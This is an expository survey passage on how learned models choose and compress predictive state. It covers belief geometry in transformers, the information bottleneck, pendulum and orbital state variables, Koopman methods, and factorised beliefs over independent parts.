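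Their other source, which is better evidence, emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. A forecaster who knows where each group of three begins gives 0 and 1 equal odds for both the first and second bits. But after seeing the first bit, the forecaster also knows that the next two symbols must be equal if it was 0 and different if it was 1. A network that kept only its next-symbol forecast would lose this information. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the 36 possible beliefs as laid out in the network closely matched the true distances (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Next-symbol probabilities accounted for the layout much less well (an R² of 0.31).

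No single layer contained the full set of beliefs for this source. Shai and colleagues found them only when they concatenated the activations of all layers, which also gives a probe more inputs to fit. Still, it makes sense for the last layer to drop distinctions that don't affect the next symbol.

To predict as well as possible, a recurrent network must keep all the information about the future in its internal state, because that state is all it carries forward. This argument does not apply directly to a transformer, which has access to the earlier symbols. A transformer's beliefs also need not be readable by a linear probe. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the task with the two random bits perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. Training seems to favour the linear layout for reasons the theory does not explain.

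The experiments used sources with only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by the rule that produces the fractal or whether its forecasts depend on those beliefs. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criteria for world models, the experiments therefore show that the beliefs are readable but not that they are causal. For a board game or ordinary language, a full belief would need more numbers than the network has, so the network must compress any beliefs it holds about such domains, perhaps by tracking parts of the world separately or by discarding some information from the past.

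### What a compressed state can forget

Compressing an observation is different from compressing the information it carries about the future. In a film of 64 by 64 pixels, for example, a ball might move steadily in front of static, with every background pixel turning black or white at random in each frame. The static carries about 4,000 bits a frame. If the ball covers 50 pixels, a program that tries to reproduce each frame as faithfully as possible will use nearly all its bits on the static, and if it has too few, it can leave out the ball with little loss of accuracy. A program that predicts future frames should instead keep the ball's position and velocity and discard the static, which has no bearing on the next frame. Recording the position to the nearest pixel takes 12 bits, and the velocity takes a few more. Shalizi and Crutchfield observe that being able to predict implies being able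 to compress, but not the other way round.

A state can't omit static just because it is random. If the same random pattern appeared in every frame, a forecaster would have to store it to predict the next one.

In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek put this trade-off into a formula, the information bottleneck, which Susanne Still later applied to prediction over time. The task is to find a rule, possibly a random one, that turns the past into a memory Z and makes the following as small as possible:

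I(past; Z) − β · I(Z; future)

I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term, which should be small, measures how much of the past the memory retains, and the second, which should be large, measures how much the memory reveals about the future. The number β is how many extra bits of memory one extra bit of information about the future can justify. Recording a pixel of the changing static adds one bit to the first term and nothing to the second, so the best memory leaves it out at any β.

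A memory cannot contain more information about the future than about the past, so with β at 1 or below, the best choice is to remember nothing. Susanne Still, James Crutchfield and Christopher Ellison showed in 2010 that the solution approaches the predictive states as β grows without limit.

The two sources above behave differently in between. In the even process, the state takes 0.918 bits, and according to *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) the past shares the same 0.918 bits with the future. All of the memory is therefore useful for prediction, and it is worth storing once β exceeds 1. In the three-state source, the predictive state takes about 2.7 bits, but the past shares only 0.147 bits with the future. Compared with remembering nothing, storing that state is worthwhile only if β is above about 18. A cruder memory, which records only whether the last symbol was a 1, takes 0.81 bits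 and gives 0.12 bits about the next symbol alone. It therefore keeps more than four-fifths of the predictive information with two states instead of infinitely many.

The formula does not determine how the memory is arranged. Renaming the values of Z changes neither term, so a scrambled code for the ball's position and velocity gets the same score as two separate numbers. The formula also weights every bit of information about the future equally, even though where the ball will be matters more to a goalkeeper than whether the crowd will be waving flags.

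### States for choosing actions

The predictive states are minimal only for predicting futures of all lengths, which Shalizi and Crutchfield call "the hardest job". For an easier job, they can be merged further. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, distinguish several ways of merging states by what an agent must still be able to work out.

Bisimulation is the most demanding criterion for merging states. Two states can be merged only if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of moving to each merged class. An agent can then still simulate the world using only the merged classes.

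A second kind keeps only the values of actions. Q*(s, a) is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Two states can merge if Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a. The agent still knows how good each action is, including how much reward a mistake would lose, but it can no longer predict what the world will look like afterwards. The coarsest kind requires only that both states have the same best action.

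Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, tested which of these descriptions language models hold while they plan. The model is given a row of containers with objects in them and has to list the steps that turn one arrangement into another. The possible steps are moving left or right, picking up an object and putting one down. In one example, the agent stands beside a basket and has to pick up the letter inside it next. To preserve the dynamics, a description must include where every object is, what the agent holds, where it stands and the target arrangement. It can omit the containers' names, since no action changes them. To preserve the action values, it needs the agent's position, what the agent holds, what is within reach, the remaining stops and the next object to handle. To preserve only the best action, it needs just the fact that the next object to handle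 is the letter and that the letter is within reach.

The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Pythia, all now several generations old. Most could hardly do the task until Li, Cao and Cheung trained them on it, which raised the success rate of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters from 3 to 88 per cent on the simpler of two versions. They then trained probes on the activity from which a model picks its next step, and scored them on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect reading gives 100. Training on the task had raised the scores for the agent's position, the remaining stops and the direction of the next object by about 40 to 70 points. It changed the scores for the contents of the containers and their names by less than 5 points. The successful models kept the information needed to choose actions and mostly dropped the information needed to simulate the world, much as people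 in the ramp experiments remembered which side of the line a cube had stopped on but forgot exactly where.

The models still had the information described as dropped. When Li, Cao and Cheung probed the activity at the words for the objects themselves, they could read each object's current location almost perfectly, with a score of about 96. That information was missing where the models chose the next step. The activity there instead indicated which objects were within reach, which is the result of combining their locations with the agent's position. The finding therefore describes the information present where a model chooses its next step, and does not show that the network as a whole lacks a fuller description. Probes also cannot show whether the model uses the information they detect.

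The choice of task matters for other experiments too. Li, Cao and Cheung point out that in the board game Othello, the set of legal moves nearly determines the board. So a network that had learned only enough to make legal moves would be hard to distinguish from one with a general model of the game.

Later work fits the view that the task shapes the state. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) gives language-model agents an explicit program that reduces the text they receive to a few lasting variables. For a household task of finding an object and putting it somewhere, the program learned to track the agent's location, the places already searched, the target location, what the agent was carrying and the phase of the task. For a science task, it kept a small symbolic model of the entities and their locations. Hiding a group of variables significantly lowered the agent's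 success for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36 percentage points. Because these variables belong to an explicit program, the results are only indirect evidence of what the language model encodes in its own activity.

Researchers still disagree on that question. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) contrasts two findings about the descriptions that language models build while reading a prompt. Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that a longer prompt can make a model's activity reorganise suddenly to match the situation in the prompt. Lepori and colleagues argued in 2026 that the model may be unable to use this new arrangement to make its next predictions.

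## Choosing variables for physical motion

Computational mechanics determines which pasts a forecaster has to tell apart, but not which variables to describe them with. For moving objects, the default in classical mechanics is two numbers, a position and a velocity, for each degree of freedom, meaning each independent way the system can move. A forecaster needs both starting values because forces determine only how the velocity changes.

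### Counting the variables

A pendulum swinging in a plane has one degree of freedom, so it needs two variables. A double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first, has two degrees of freedom and needs four variables. If one of its arms can also stretch, it needs six. A planet moving in three dimensions also needs six.

Conservation laws can lower the count. Suppose somebody always releases a one-metre pendulum from rest at 20 degrees. Without friction, its energy never changes, which ties the velocity to the angle:

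ω² = 2(g/L)(cos θ − cos 20°)

At 10 degrees, for example, the bob must be moving at 0.94 radians per second in one direction or the other. On a graph of velocity against angle, the possible states form a closed loop, and one number, the distance travelled round the loop, fixes the state. One number is enough only while every swing has the same energy. If somebody releases the bob from a different height, the forecaster needs two numbers again.

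Even the single number has a drawback, because it has to jump somewhere on the loop, as a compass bearing jumps from 359 degrees to 0. In *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic dynamics*, Floryan (2021) covers the set of possible states with overlapping patches, each with its own coordinates, and argues that a model needs such patches to reach the minimum number of variables.

### Replacing velocity with an earlier reading

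Two successive frames were enough to work out the pendulum's velocity. Delay embedding skips that step and uses several successive readings of the same quantity as the state. Suppose a one-metre pendulum is at 0.49 radians in one frame and at 0.50 radians in the next, 0.02 seconds later. Its average velocity between the frames was 0.5 radians per second. By the next interval, gravity has reduced this by 9.8 × sin(0.50) × 0.02, or about 0.094, so the pendulum moves on by 0.406 × 0.02 radians. In one line:

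next = 2(0.50) − 0.49 − 9.8(0.02²) sin(0.50) ≈ 0.508 radians

The formula contains two angles and no velocity. Takens's theorem uses five readings for a two-variable system because it covers almost any smooth measurement, including some that take the same value in several different states. One exception is a sensor that records only the bob's height. It gives identical readings for a swing and its mirror image, so no number of readings is enough to tell which side the bob is on.

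The time between readings matters too. If readings are very close together, small measurement errors become large errors in velocity. In the example, an error of 0.001 radians in one angle changes the estimated velocity by 0.05 radians per second, a tenth of the true value. If the readings are too far apart, the pendulum may reverse between them. Moore, Mann and Chen (2024), in *Automated Global Analysis of Experimental Dynamics through Low-Dimensional Linear Embeddings*, found that the length of the delay strongly affected their networks' forecasts. They chose the delay before training, using the mutual information in the recorded motion.

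### Many states, equal forecasts

Two successive angles predict the pendulum as well as an angle and a velocity do, and there are infinitely many other choices. Let F be the rule that takes a state s to the next one, and let T be any invertible transformation, with z = T(s). Then z has a rule of its own:

z(next) = T(F(T⁻¹(z)))

A forecaster who has only the variables z can convert them to the variables s, predict, and convert the result back without losing anything. Predictive accuracy therefore can't show which variables are the right ones, and data can't single out one set without extra assumptions.

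The transformation must be invertible. Strictly, kinetic and potential energy cannot replace a pendulum's angle and velocity, although *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that they could. The bob can have the same two energies on either side of its lowest point, whether it is moving towards that point or away from it. It falls in the first case and rises in the second, so the energies do not determine even their own next values.

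Astronomers have a similar choice for planets. They can describe the Earth's motion with three position coordinates and three velocity components, but its position changes by about 2.6 million kilometres a day and its velocity keeps changing direction. They often use six orbital elements instead. Two give the size and shape of the ellipse, three give its orientation in space, and one gives the planet's place along it. If only the Sun pulls on the planet, the first five never change and the sixth, suitably defined, grows by the same amount every day, so forecasting the elements takes a single addition.

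If a massive body passes nearby, the rule for position and velocity gains one term, the body's pull on the planet. The orbital elements all begin to drift, at rates that depend on where both bodies are. Astronomers can manage this drift when the disturbance is weak, but in a close encounter the elements change quickly and lose their advantage. If the Sun's pull vanished, as the string's did when somebody cut it, position and velocity would still give the planet's path, now a straight line, while the elements would describe an ellipse that the planet no longer follows.

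Both sets predict an undisturbed orbit equally well, so a modeller needs another reason to choose one. Slow change favours the elements, as does simplicity if nothing disturbs the orbit. Locality in time favours position and velocity, which describe where the planet is now and how it is moving, whereas the elements include the direction of its closest approach to the Sun, which may be months away. Symmetry also favours position and velocity. Gravity works the same way in every direction, so its equation for position looks the same however we turn the axes. The elements are defined relative to a reference plane, and one of the angles is undefined if the orbit lies in that plane.

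Validity under disturbance should probably count most for a structured world model, because the model has to handle interventions. But the automatic methods for finding variables are mostly designed for the other properties.

### Estimating the number from video

Chen and colleagues tried to find the number of variables from video alone. Their network takes two successive frames, each 128 by 128 pixels in three colours (49,152 numbers), and predicts the next two. In between, it compresses the information into 8,192 numbers in one version and 64 in another.

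A pendulum needs far fewer than 64 numbers. If its state has two variables, the codes for all its frames should lie on a curved two-dimensional sheet within the 64-dimensional space. Chen and colleagues measure the dimension of this set of codes, which they call the intrinsic dimension, by counting neighbours. On a sheet, doubling the radius around a point quadruples the number of points inside, and in d dimensions it multiplies the number by 2ᵈ. If 50 codes lie within a certain distance of a given code and 800 lie within twice that distance, the dimension is log₂(800/50) = 4. They use Levina and Bickel's algorithm, which makes a finer version of this calculation around every code and averages the results. A second network then compresses the codes to that number of variables. Narrowing the first network instead did not work, because its predictions broke down before it reached that number.

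"Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data" (2022) applies a method for estimating how many state variables a system has from video to nine physical systems. The estimate for the rigid double pendulum was 4.7, while the correct answer is 4 (Columbia Engineering, 2022). The method returned 8 variables for an air dancer (the inflatable figure that waves outside car dealerships), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire.

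Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. Ordinary rounding would have turned 4.7 into 5 instead of 4, so the correct answer depended partly on a fact about mechanics that the method was supposed to do without. In *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) later rounded to the nearest whole number. They obtained 2.10 for a single pendulum and 4.39 for a double one. For a fluid flowing past a cylinder, they obtained 2.52 and rounded it to 3, which agrees with earlier mathematical analysis, whereas rounding to the nearest even number would have given 2.

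Nobody knows the true number of variables for the lava lamp or the fire. The method also counts only the ways the filmed states differ. If every film showed a frictionless pendulum released from 20 degrees, the codes should form a loop and the estimate should be near 1. The estimate of 24 variables for the fire therefore applies to those films at that resolution, and is weak evidence of how many variables the burning gas has.

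The small set of variables helped with long forecasts. In a rollout, a model receives its own predictions as input and can drift further from reality at each step. When Chen and colleagues passed rollouts for a double pendulum through 64 or 8,192 numbers, the pictures soon became blurred or showed only the background. With four variables, the pictures kept showing a double pendulum, because a four-variable code can represent little else. Its single-step predictions were less accurate, however, so the best forecasts used the larger code for several steps and then the four variables for one. Average pixel error did not reflect the difference in stability, because an empty background could have a lower error than a sharp picture with the pendulum slightly out of place.

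The variables are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to convert them into familiar quantities, using the correct values for 30 per cent of the data. For a single pendulum, its average errors were about 6 degrees in the angle and 43 degrees per second in the velocity. For the double pendulum, they were about 10 degrees and between 88 and 127 degrees per second. The same test on the main linear components of the larger codes gave much larger errors. However, the method works only for someone who already knows which quantities to look for. According to Columbia Engineering, two of the double pendulum's four variables roughly matched the angles of the arms, but the team could not match the other two to any velocity, energy or combination it tried. Each time the team restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones, as one would expect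 if any invertible transformation of the variables is equally acceptable.

Huang and colleagues narrowed the choice by requiring the variables to change slowly. In the earlier work, the variables could take very different values for two successive states of a pendulum, so their rates of change meant little. Huang and colleagues penalised such jumps during training. A variable that never changes would meet this requirement but be useless, so they also made the values spread out. They could then train another network to estimate the variables' rates of change at every state and look for states where these were zero. For the pendulum, this correctly identified the state in which the bob hangs straight down at rest. The estimated frequency of small oscillations was 5 per cent too low for the pendulum and 19 per cent too high for a mass on a spring. Huang and colleagues recommend treating such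 results as a starting point for further analysis.

### Searching for short equations

Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, look for variables that obey short equations. They give the move to Sun-centred coordinates in astronomy as a historical example of how much the choice matters. Their method extends an earlier one called SINDy, in which a person writes down a library of candidate terms, such as z, z² and sin z, and a program fits the rate of change as a weighted sum of them:

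dz/dt = Θ(z) Ξ

Θ(z) is the list of terms and Ξ is the table of weights. SINDy sets small weights to zero, which leaves a sparse equation, one with few terms. It works only if the data are already in suitable variables, so Champion and colleagues train a network to find the variables z while they fit the weights. Their training penalises errors in reconstructing the input, errors in the rates of change, and the use of too many terms.

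The pendulum shows why the last penalty affects the choice of variables. In units where g/L is 1, the angle has an acceleration of −sin θ. We could also describe the pendulum by the sideways displacement of the bob, u = sin θ. As long as the swing stays below 90 degrees, the angle and the displacement determine each other. But if v is the rate of change of u, the acceleration of u is

−u√(1 − u²) − u v²/(1 − u²)

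Both equations are exact, but only the first fits a library of simple terms, so the penalty pushes the network towards the angle.

In tests on simulated video of a pendulum, five of ten training runs found the correct equation. Champion and colleagues had told the program to look for one variable and its rate of change, and it could find the sine only because the library contained it. In another test, they hid the Lorenz system, a chaotic set of three equations, in 128-dimensional data. The method found equations with seven terms, the same number as the original, but they looked different until Champion and colleagues changed the variables again. Sparsity had reduced the number of possible descriptions, but not to one.

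Champion and colleagues suggest reusing an equation found this way when the camera changes, by keeping its terms and retraining only the part of the network that turns pictures into variables. The main practical weakness of their 2019 method is that it needs almost noise-free data, because estimating rates of change magnifies noise. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) addresses this by adding a network that separates noise from the signal.

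### Making the motion linear

Instead of looking for few variables, one can look for variables that make the dynamics linear, so that each next value is a weighted sum of the current values. Linear systems are much easier to analyse and control. Consider a system with two variables:

x(next) = 0.9x

y(next) = 0.5y + x²

The x² term in y(next) = 0.5y + x² makes the system nonlinear. If we track w = x² as a third variable, then w(next) = 0.81w and y(next) = 0.5y + w, so every rule is a weighted sum of the variables.

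In 1931 Bernard Koopman showed how to generalise this trick. Let g be any measurement of the state, such as x, x² or the bob's height. The Koopman operator K turns g into a new measurement, whose value now is the value g will have one step later:

(Kg)(s) = g(F(s))

The operator is linear even if F is not, because the future value of a sum of two measurements is the sum of their future values.

Usually the list of variables never ends. For a pendulum, the rate of change of ω involves sin θ, so we add sin θ to the list. Its rate of change is ω cos θ, so we add that too, but then we also need ω² sin θ and sin θ cos θ, and so on. The Koopman operator is generally infinite-dimensional. An eigenfunction of this operator is a measurement that is multiplied by the same number at every step, like x and w in the example. According to *Bilevel optimization for data-driven learning of Koopman embeddings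 using kernel-based autoencoders* (2026), it may be impossible to write the original state as a weighted sum of finitely many eigenfunctions.

In practice, researchers use a finite linear approximation, and its size varies widely. The Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a particle rolling between two valleys, has two variables. Moore and colleagues cite earlier linear models of it with 21, 100 and 1,000 dimensions, while their own needed six. They used three dimensions for a pendulum that gradually comes to rest. A linear model does not always need extra dimensions. For a standard model of a nerve cell, three linear variables were enough to replace the original four.

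A frictionless pendulum is harder to model with a linear system because its frequency depends on its energy. A one-metre pendulum takes about 2.0 seconds to swing back and forth through a small angle and about 2.4 seconds when released from 90 degrees, and releases from angles in between give every period in between. But a linear system with finitely many variables has only a fixed list of frequencies. *Residual-Guided Dictionary Learning for Spectrally Accurate Koopman Approximation* (2026) compares its method on this pendulum with a standard set of 60 functions, thirty times the number of state variables. *KoopGen* (2026) uses two linear operators and a network that shifts the weight between them as the pendulum moves, which brings back some of the nonlinearity that the Koopman approach was meant to remove.

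More dimensions can also introduce false patterns. A model's predictions for the next step may improve while some of its supposed eigenfunctions do not behave like eigenfunctions of the real system. Sakata, Miyauchi and Kawahara (2026), in *Understanding Latent-Dimension Scaling in Dynamical-System Learning through Spectral Reliability*, check for this with the relative residual

‖Kg − λg‖ / ‖g‖

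which is zero if one step really multiplies g by λ. They trained one model to reduce this residual and another to predict its own variables one step ahead, and tested both on six chaotic systems. Both had lower typical rollout errors at the largest size than at the smallest. But the error fell at every increase in size for four of the six systems with the residual method, compared with one for the other model. The residual method also had lower typical errors for every system and size. So the benefit of a larger state depends partly on whether training rewards variables that follow the system's actual dynamics.

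### Gases and double pendulums

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with three position coordinates and three velocity components. Yet for a fixed amount of gas at rest, pressure, volume and temperature are enough for many predictions, and any two of them determine the third. If somebody slowly halves the volume while keeping the temperature constant, the pressure doubles. Nearly all arrangements of the molecules with the same volume and temperature give the same pressure to within about one part in a hundred billion, because the pressure averages over an enormous number of collisions with the walls.

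This description works only when the gas has settled. Just after somebody removes a partition between the full and empty halves of a box, the gas has no single pressure. Until the gas settles, a forecaster also needs to know how density and velocity vary across the box.

The four variables of a double pendulum are a complete state, but at high energy its motion is chaotic, so small differences between states grow roughly exponentially until they are as large as the motion itself. If the error in an angle grows tenfold every second, an initial error of 0.001 degrees becomes 10 degrees after four seconds. Measuring the angle a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only three seconds.

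Huang and colleagues observed this in films of a real double pendulum by comparing pairs that began in nearly the same state. The paired paths stayed close together when the motion was regular, as it typically is at low energy, and separated widely when it was chaotic. Adding variables does not remove this limit. Moore and colleagues found little relation between the number of dimensions in their linear models of a double pendulum and the prediction error. Sakata and colleagues did reduce errors for chaotic systems by using more dimensions, but a better approximation of the dynamics only delays the point at which small errors grow large enough to spoil the prediction.

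The molecules of a gas also move chaotically, and their individual paths cannot be forecast for long, but the pressure remains predictable because it does not depend on those paths. Some properties of smaller chaotic systems are predictable in the same way. Champion and colleagues recovered equations for the Lorenz system whose solutions stayed within 1 per cent of the true path for the length of the training examples, then drifted away. The solutions still traced the same two-lobed shape as the original system. A long forecast that misses the true path is therefore weak evidence that a model of a chaotic system has the wrong variables, and the overall pattern of its motion is a better test.

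## Splitting the state into parts

The methods for choosing variables treat the state as one list of numbers. But most scenes contain several things that move largely independently, and a model can track each separately. This gives a factorised state, whereas a joint state covers every combination of the parts.

### Three balls in a hundred cells

Suppose a red, a blue and a green ball lie on a board with 100 cells. At every step, each ball stays put or rolls at random into a neighbouring cell. For now, the balls can share a cell without affecting each other, so there are 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, possible arrangements.

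Splitting the state saves space when a forecaster is unsure where the balls are. A joint belief needs a probability for each of the million arrangements, which means 999,999 numbers (the last follows because they add up to one). Three separate beliefs need 99 numbers each, or 297 in all. The rule for the motion shrinks even more. A joint table, with the probability of going from any arrangement to any other, has a trillion entries, while three separate tables have 10,000 each, or 30,000 in all. If the forecaster knows where the balls are, splitting the state doesn't make them shorter to record, because one arrangement out of a million takes about 20 bits, and so do three cells at 6.6 bits each.

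Smaller tables also take less data to fill in. A film of 10,000 steps shows at most 1 per cent of the million arrangements, so the rest of the joint table's rows stay empty. The same film shows each ball in each cell 100 times on average, which is enough for a fair estimate of where it goes next. If the balls are alike, they can share one table, with 300 examples per cell. Even when the balls form an arrangement that never occurred in the film, the forecaster can predict the next arrangement by multiplying three probabilities. The split therefore helps both compression and prediction, as long as the balls move independently.

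### When the parts become linked

Keeping a separate belief about each of the three balls loses no information if the balls stay independent given the observations. This happens, for example, if the balls start out independent and each has its own blurry camera. A reading of the red ball then gives no information about the blue one, and the probability of any arrangement is the product of three separate probabilities, one for each ball.

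Separate beliefs about each ball are still enough when one ball influences another, provided the influence passes through something the forecaster observes. For example, somebody might watch the red ball's camera and nudge the blue ball towards whatever cell the camera shows. Over time, the balls' positions would become correlated. But a forecaster with the same camera reading knows which way the nudge went, and would learn nothing more about it from the red ball's true position.

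A glimpse that could be of either ball links the beliefs about them. Suppose the red ball and the blue ball are each equally likely to be in cell 12 or cell 40, independently of each other. A picture of cell 12 in poor light shows exactly one ball, but not its colour. Only two arrangements remain, red in 12 and blue in 40 or the reverse, each with probability one half. Each ball is still equally likely to be in either cell, so the separate beliefs are the same as before the picture, and keeping only those beliefs loses one bit of information. If the red ball later turns up in cell 12, the joint belief places the blue ball in cell 40 with certainty, while the separate belief about the blue ball still gives even odds.

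Collisions have a similar effect. If two balls may have collided, seeing one change direction makes it more likely that the other did too. Correlations can also arise between balls that never touched. If the red ball may have hit the blue one, and blue may then have hit green, red's position carries information about green's. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) gives an example with only a few connections between variables, in which every variable is correlated with every other by the third time step.

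After a collision, the belief can no longer be split into separate parts for each ball, but the rule can still be split. If the balls interact only in pairs, one shared table can give a ball's next cell from its own cell and the other ball's cell. That table has a million entries, a millionth as many as the joint table.

### Why errors from dropped correlations can stay bounded

Boyen and Koller studied a forecaster who keeps separate beliefs even though the parts interact. At every step, the forecaster combines the separate beliefs, applies the full rule for the motion, including any interactions, and adjusts for the new observation. Only then does the forecaster work out a separate belief for each part and discard the correlations between them. They measure the resulting error by the relative entropy

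D = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s))

where p is the exact belief and q the approximate one. It is zero when the two are the same.

Each time the forecaster discards correlations, this adds an error of at most some amount ε. Over thousands of steps these errors could pile up, but randomness in the motion works against this. Suppose that at each step a ball stays where it is with a probability of 80 per cent, and otherwise somebody drops it into a random cell. Even two forecasters who disagree completely about where the ball is now must agree on 20 per cent of the probability for the next step. Boyen and Koller call this guaranteed overlap the mixing rate, γ, and prove that each step multiplies the old error by at most 1 − γ. Observations do not increase the error on average. After any number of steps, the expected error is therefore at most

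ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, it never exceeds 0.05, whether the forecaster continues for ten steps or ten million.

This limit applies to the average error, so an unlikely series of observations can still cause a large error, which then shrinks. The formula also gives a limit only if the motion is random enough. Frictionless billiard balls follow a deterministic rule, so γ is zero and there is no limit. γ is also zero for balls that roll only into neighbouring cells, because two balls at opposite ends of the board have no possible next cell in common.

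Connections between the parts weaken the guarantee. If each part depends on up to r parts and influences up to q, the guaranteed rate drops from γ to (γ/r)^q. For γ = 0.2, the guaranteed rate is 0.01 when r and q are both 2, and about 0.0003 when both are 3.

Boyen and Koller tested the method on a model for monitoring freeway traffic, with ten variables in two weakly connected groups of five. Keeping a separate belief for each group took 0.11 seconds per step instead of 1.72. The error averaged 0.0007 and did not grow over 1,000 steps. The guaranteed rate for this model was only 0.00000004, which allows a far larger error, up to 25 million times ε.

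The choice of parts made a large difference to the error. Over eight runs, the error averaged 0.0006 for the two groups of five, 0.015 when Boyen and Koller split these groups further, and 0.13 for three groups they chose without regard to the connections.

### Transformers that split their beliefs

Boyen and Koller chose the parts themselves. The group that found belief fractals inside transformers in 2024 has since tested whether such networks discover the parts during ordinary training. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, begin by stating when separate beliefs are exact. For each token x, let T^(x) be a table of the probabilities that the source moves from one hidden state to another while emitting x. With two parts, the condition is

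T^(x)(i, j → k, l) = T₁^(x)(i → k) · T₂^(x)(j → l)

where the parts are in states i and j before the token and in k and l after it. Mathematicians call such a table a tensor product. If every token has a table of this form and the beliefs about the parts start out independent, they stay independent. The balls with separate cameras are a case of this, with the three camera readings together as the token.

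The main experiment ran five hidden sources side by side: three copies of Mess3, the three-state source from the earlier work, and two of a kind called Bloch Walk. A belief about either kind of source takes two numbers. At each step, each Mess3 source emitted one of three symbols and each Bloch Walk source emitted one of four, which gives 432 combinations. Each combination had its own token, with no sign that it stood for five symbols. The network's only task was to predict the next token. A joint belief about the five sources needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10.

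Shai and colleagues counted how many dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's activity. The count fell from about 100 before training to about 10 or 11 after it. Joint beliefs would have needed 135 by this measure. The main networks passed only 120 numbers from layer to layer, too few for full joint beliefs. Networks that passed 480 gave similar results, so lack of room does not explain the split.

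A low count alone does not show that each source has its own dimensions. Shai and colleagues therefore varied the symbols of one source while holding the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the activity changed. The two main directions for each source were nearly at right angles to those for the others. The split was not perfect, since the counts for the five sources added up to 14, while the count for all of them together was 12. The split was already visible in the token embedding, the list of numbers that the network assigns to each token before any further processing.

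The networks also split their beliefs when each source depended on the symbols of the sources before it, as the theory predicts. Splitting made prediction worse in another set of runs, where Shai and colleagues replaced each token, with some fixed probability, by a random one. The five symbols in a token were then either all genuine or all noise, and a forecaster could not be sure which. Evidence that one symbol was genuine was therefore also evidence that the other four were, which linked the beliefs.

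At every noise level, the activity collapsed to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. It stayed there at low noise, but at higher noise it later expanded as the network learned the correlations it had missed. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards factorised states and depart from them only when this is needed to reduce prediction error.

The cause of the collapse is not clear. One possible reason is that networks often learn the strongest regularities in their data first, and here those concern the separate sources. The output layer may also contribute, because it assigns each token a score, and adding scores multiplies probabilities, as independent parts require. Recurrent networks all encoded readable beliefs about each source, but in the larger ones the variation no longer stopped sharply at ten dimensions.

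The experiments also used small four-layer transformers and synthetic data, mostly in sequences of eight tokens. As with Mess3 alone, the beliefs can be computed from the next-symbol probabilities, so the results concern how a network arranges information it needs anyway. Shai and colleagues expect large models to factorise too, because joint beliefs would not fit in them, but they did not test this.

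### A skull drawn in two ways

Kumar, Clune and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), where they suspect that standard training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. A fractured model of the three balls might have one rule for the left half of the board and another for the right, although the balls move the same way in both. In an entangled model, adjusting the rule for the red ball might also change the forecast for the blue ball.

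Their main example is a network that draws a skull. It takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. The original network comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and letting a program vary the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same architecture and new random weights, then trained it in the standard way to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

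Plotting a neuron's value at every pixel also shows its activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. In the trained network, the pictures are a disordered patchwork until the last layer. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the whole picture and nearly always broke the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, but they also published the full set.

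The trained network might be just as orderly as the evolved one when its activity is viewed along different directions. To check this, Kumar and colleagues also changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, but the trained one did not.

They think the order of learning is responsible. The evolved skull's ancestors were first symmetric patterns, then faces, whereas the other network was trained on the finished picture from the start. In an older study they cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced larger networks when it had to match a given picture, which suggests that the fixed goal matters more than the training method.

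Their evidence about language models is much weaker. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three of three tries but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that better answers might only mean that the patchwork had grown to cover more cases. That is possible, so the behaviour of newer models cannot settle the question.

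The findings about the skull and the five sources are compatible because they concern different aspects of a network. Shai and colleagues examined activity and found different directions for separate sources. Kumar and colleagues changed weights, which determine how the network computes that activity. A network could represent its beliefs about two balls in separate directions and still update each belief with a patchwork of rules.

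The training tasks also differed. A network that must predict many combinations of five sources saves a lot by tracking each source separately. The skull network had to draw only one picture, so its training did not reward using the same weights for both sides. Kumar and colleagues suggest training such a network on two, four or eight skulls, and concede that it might then start to represent symmetry. The converse test would vary single weights in a network trained on the five sources and check whether each change affects the forecast for only one source.

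The main disagreement is about what to expect of large models, and Shai and colleagues see reasons for optimism. For now, matching outputs are poor evidence that the structure also matches.

### Objects as parts

The parts aren't labelled in a film, so a model has to find them. Objects are the natural candidate because the pieces of a solid object move together, while separate objects mostly affect each other only when they touch. In Boyen and Koller's terms, splitting the state by object puts the strong connections inside the parts and leaves weak ones between them.

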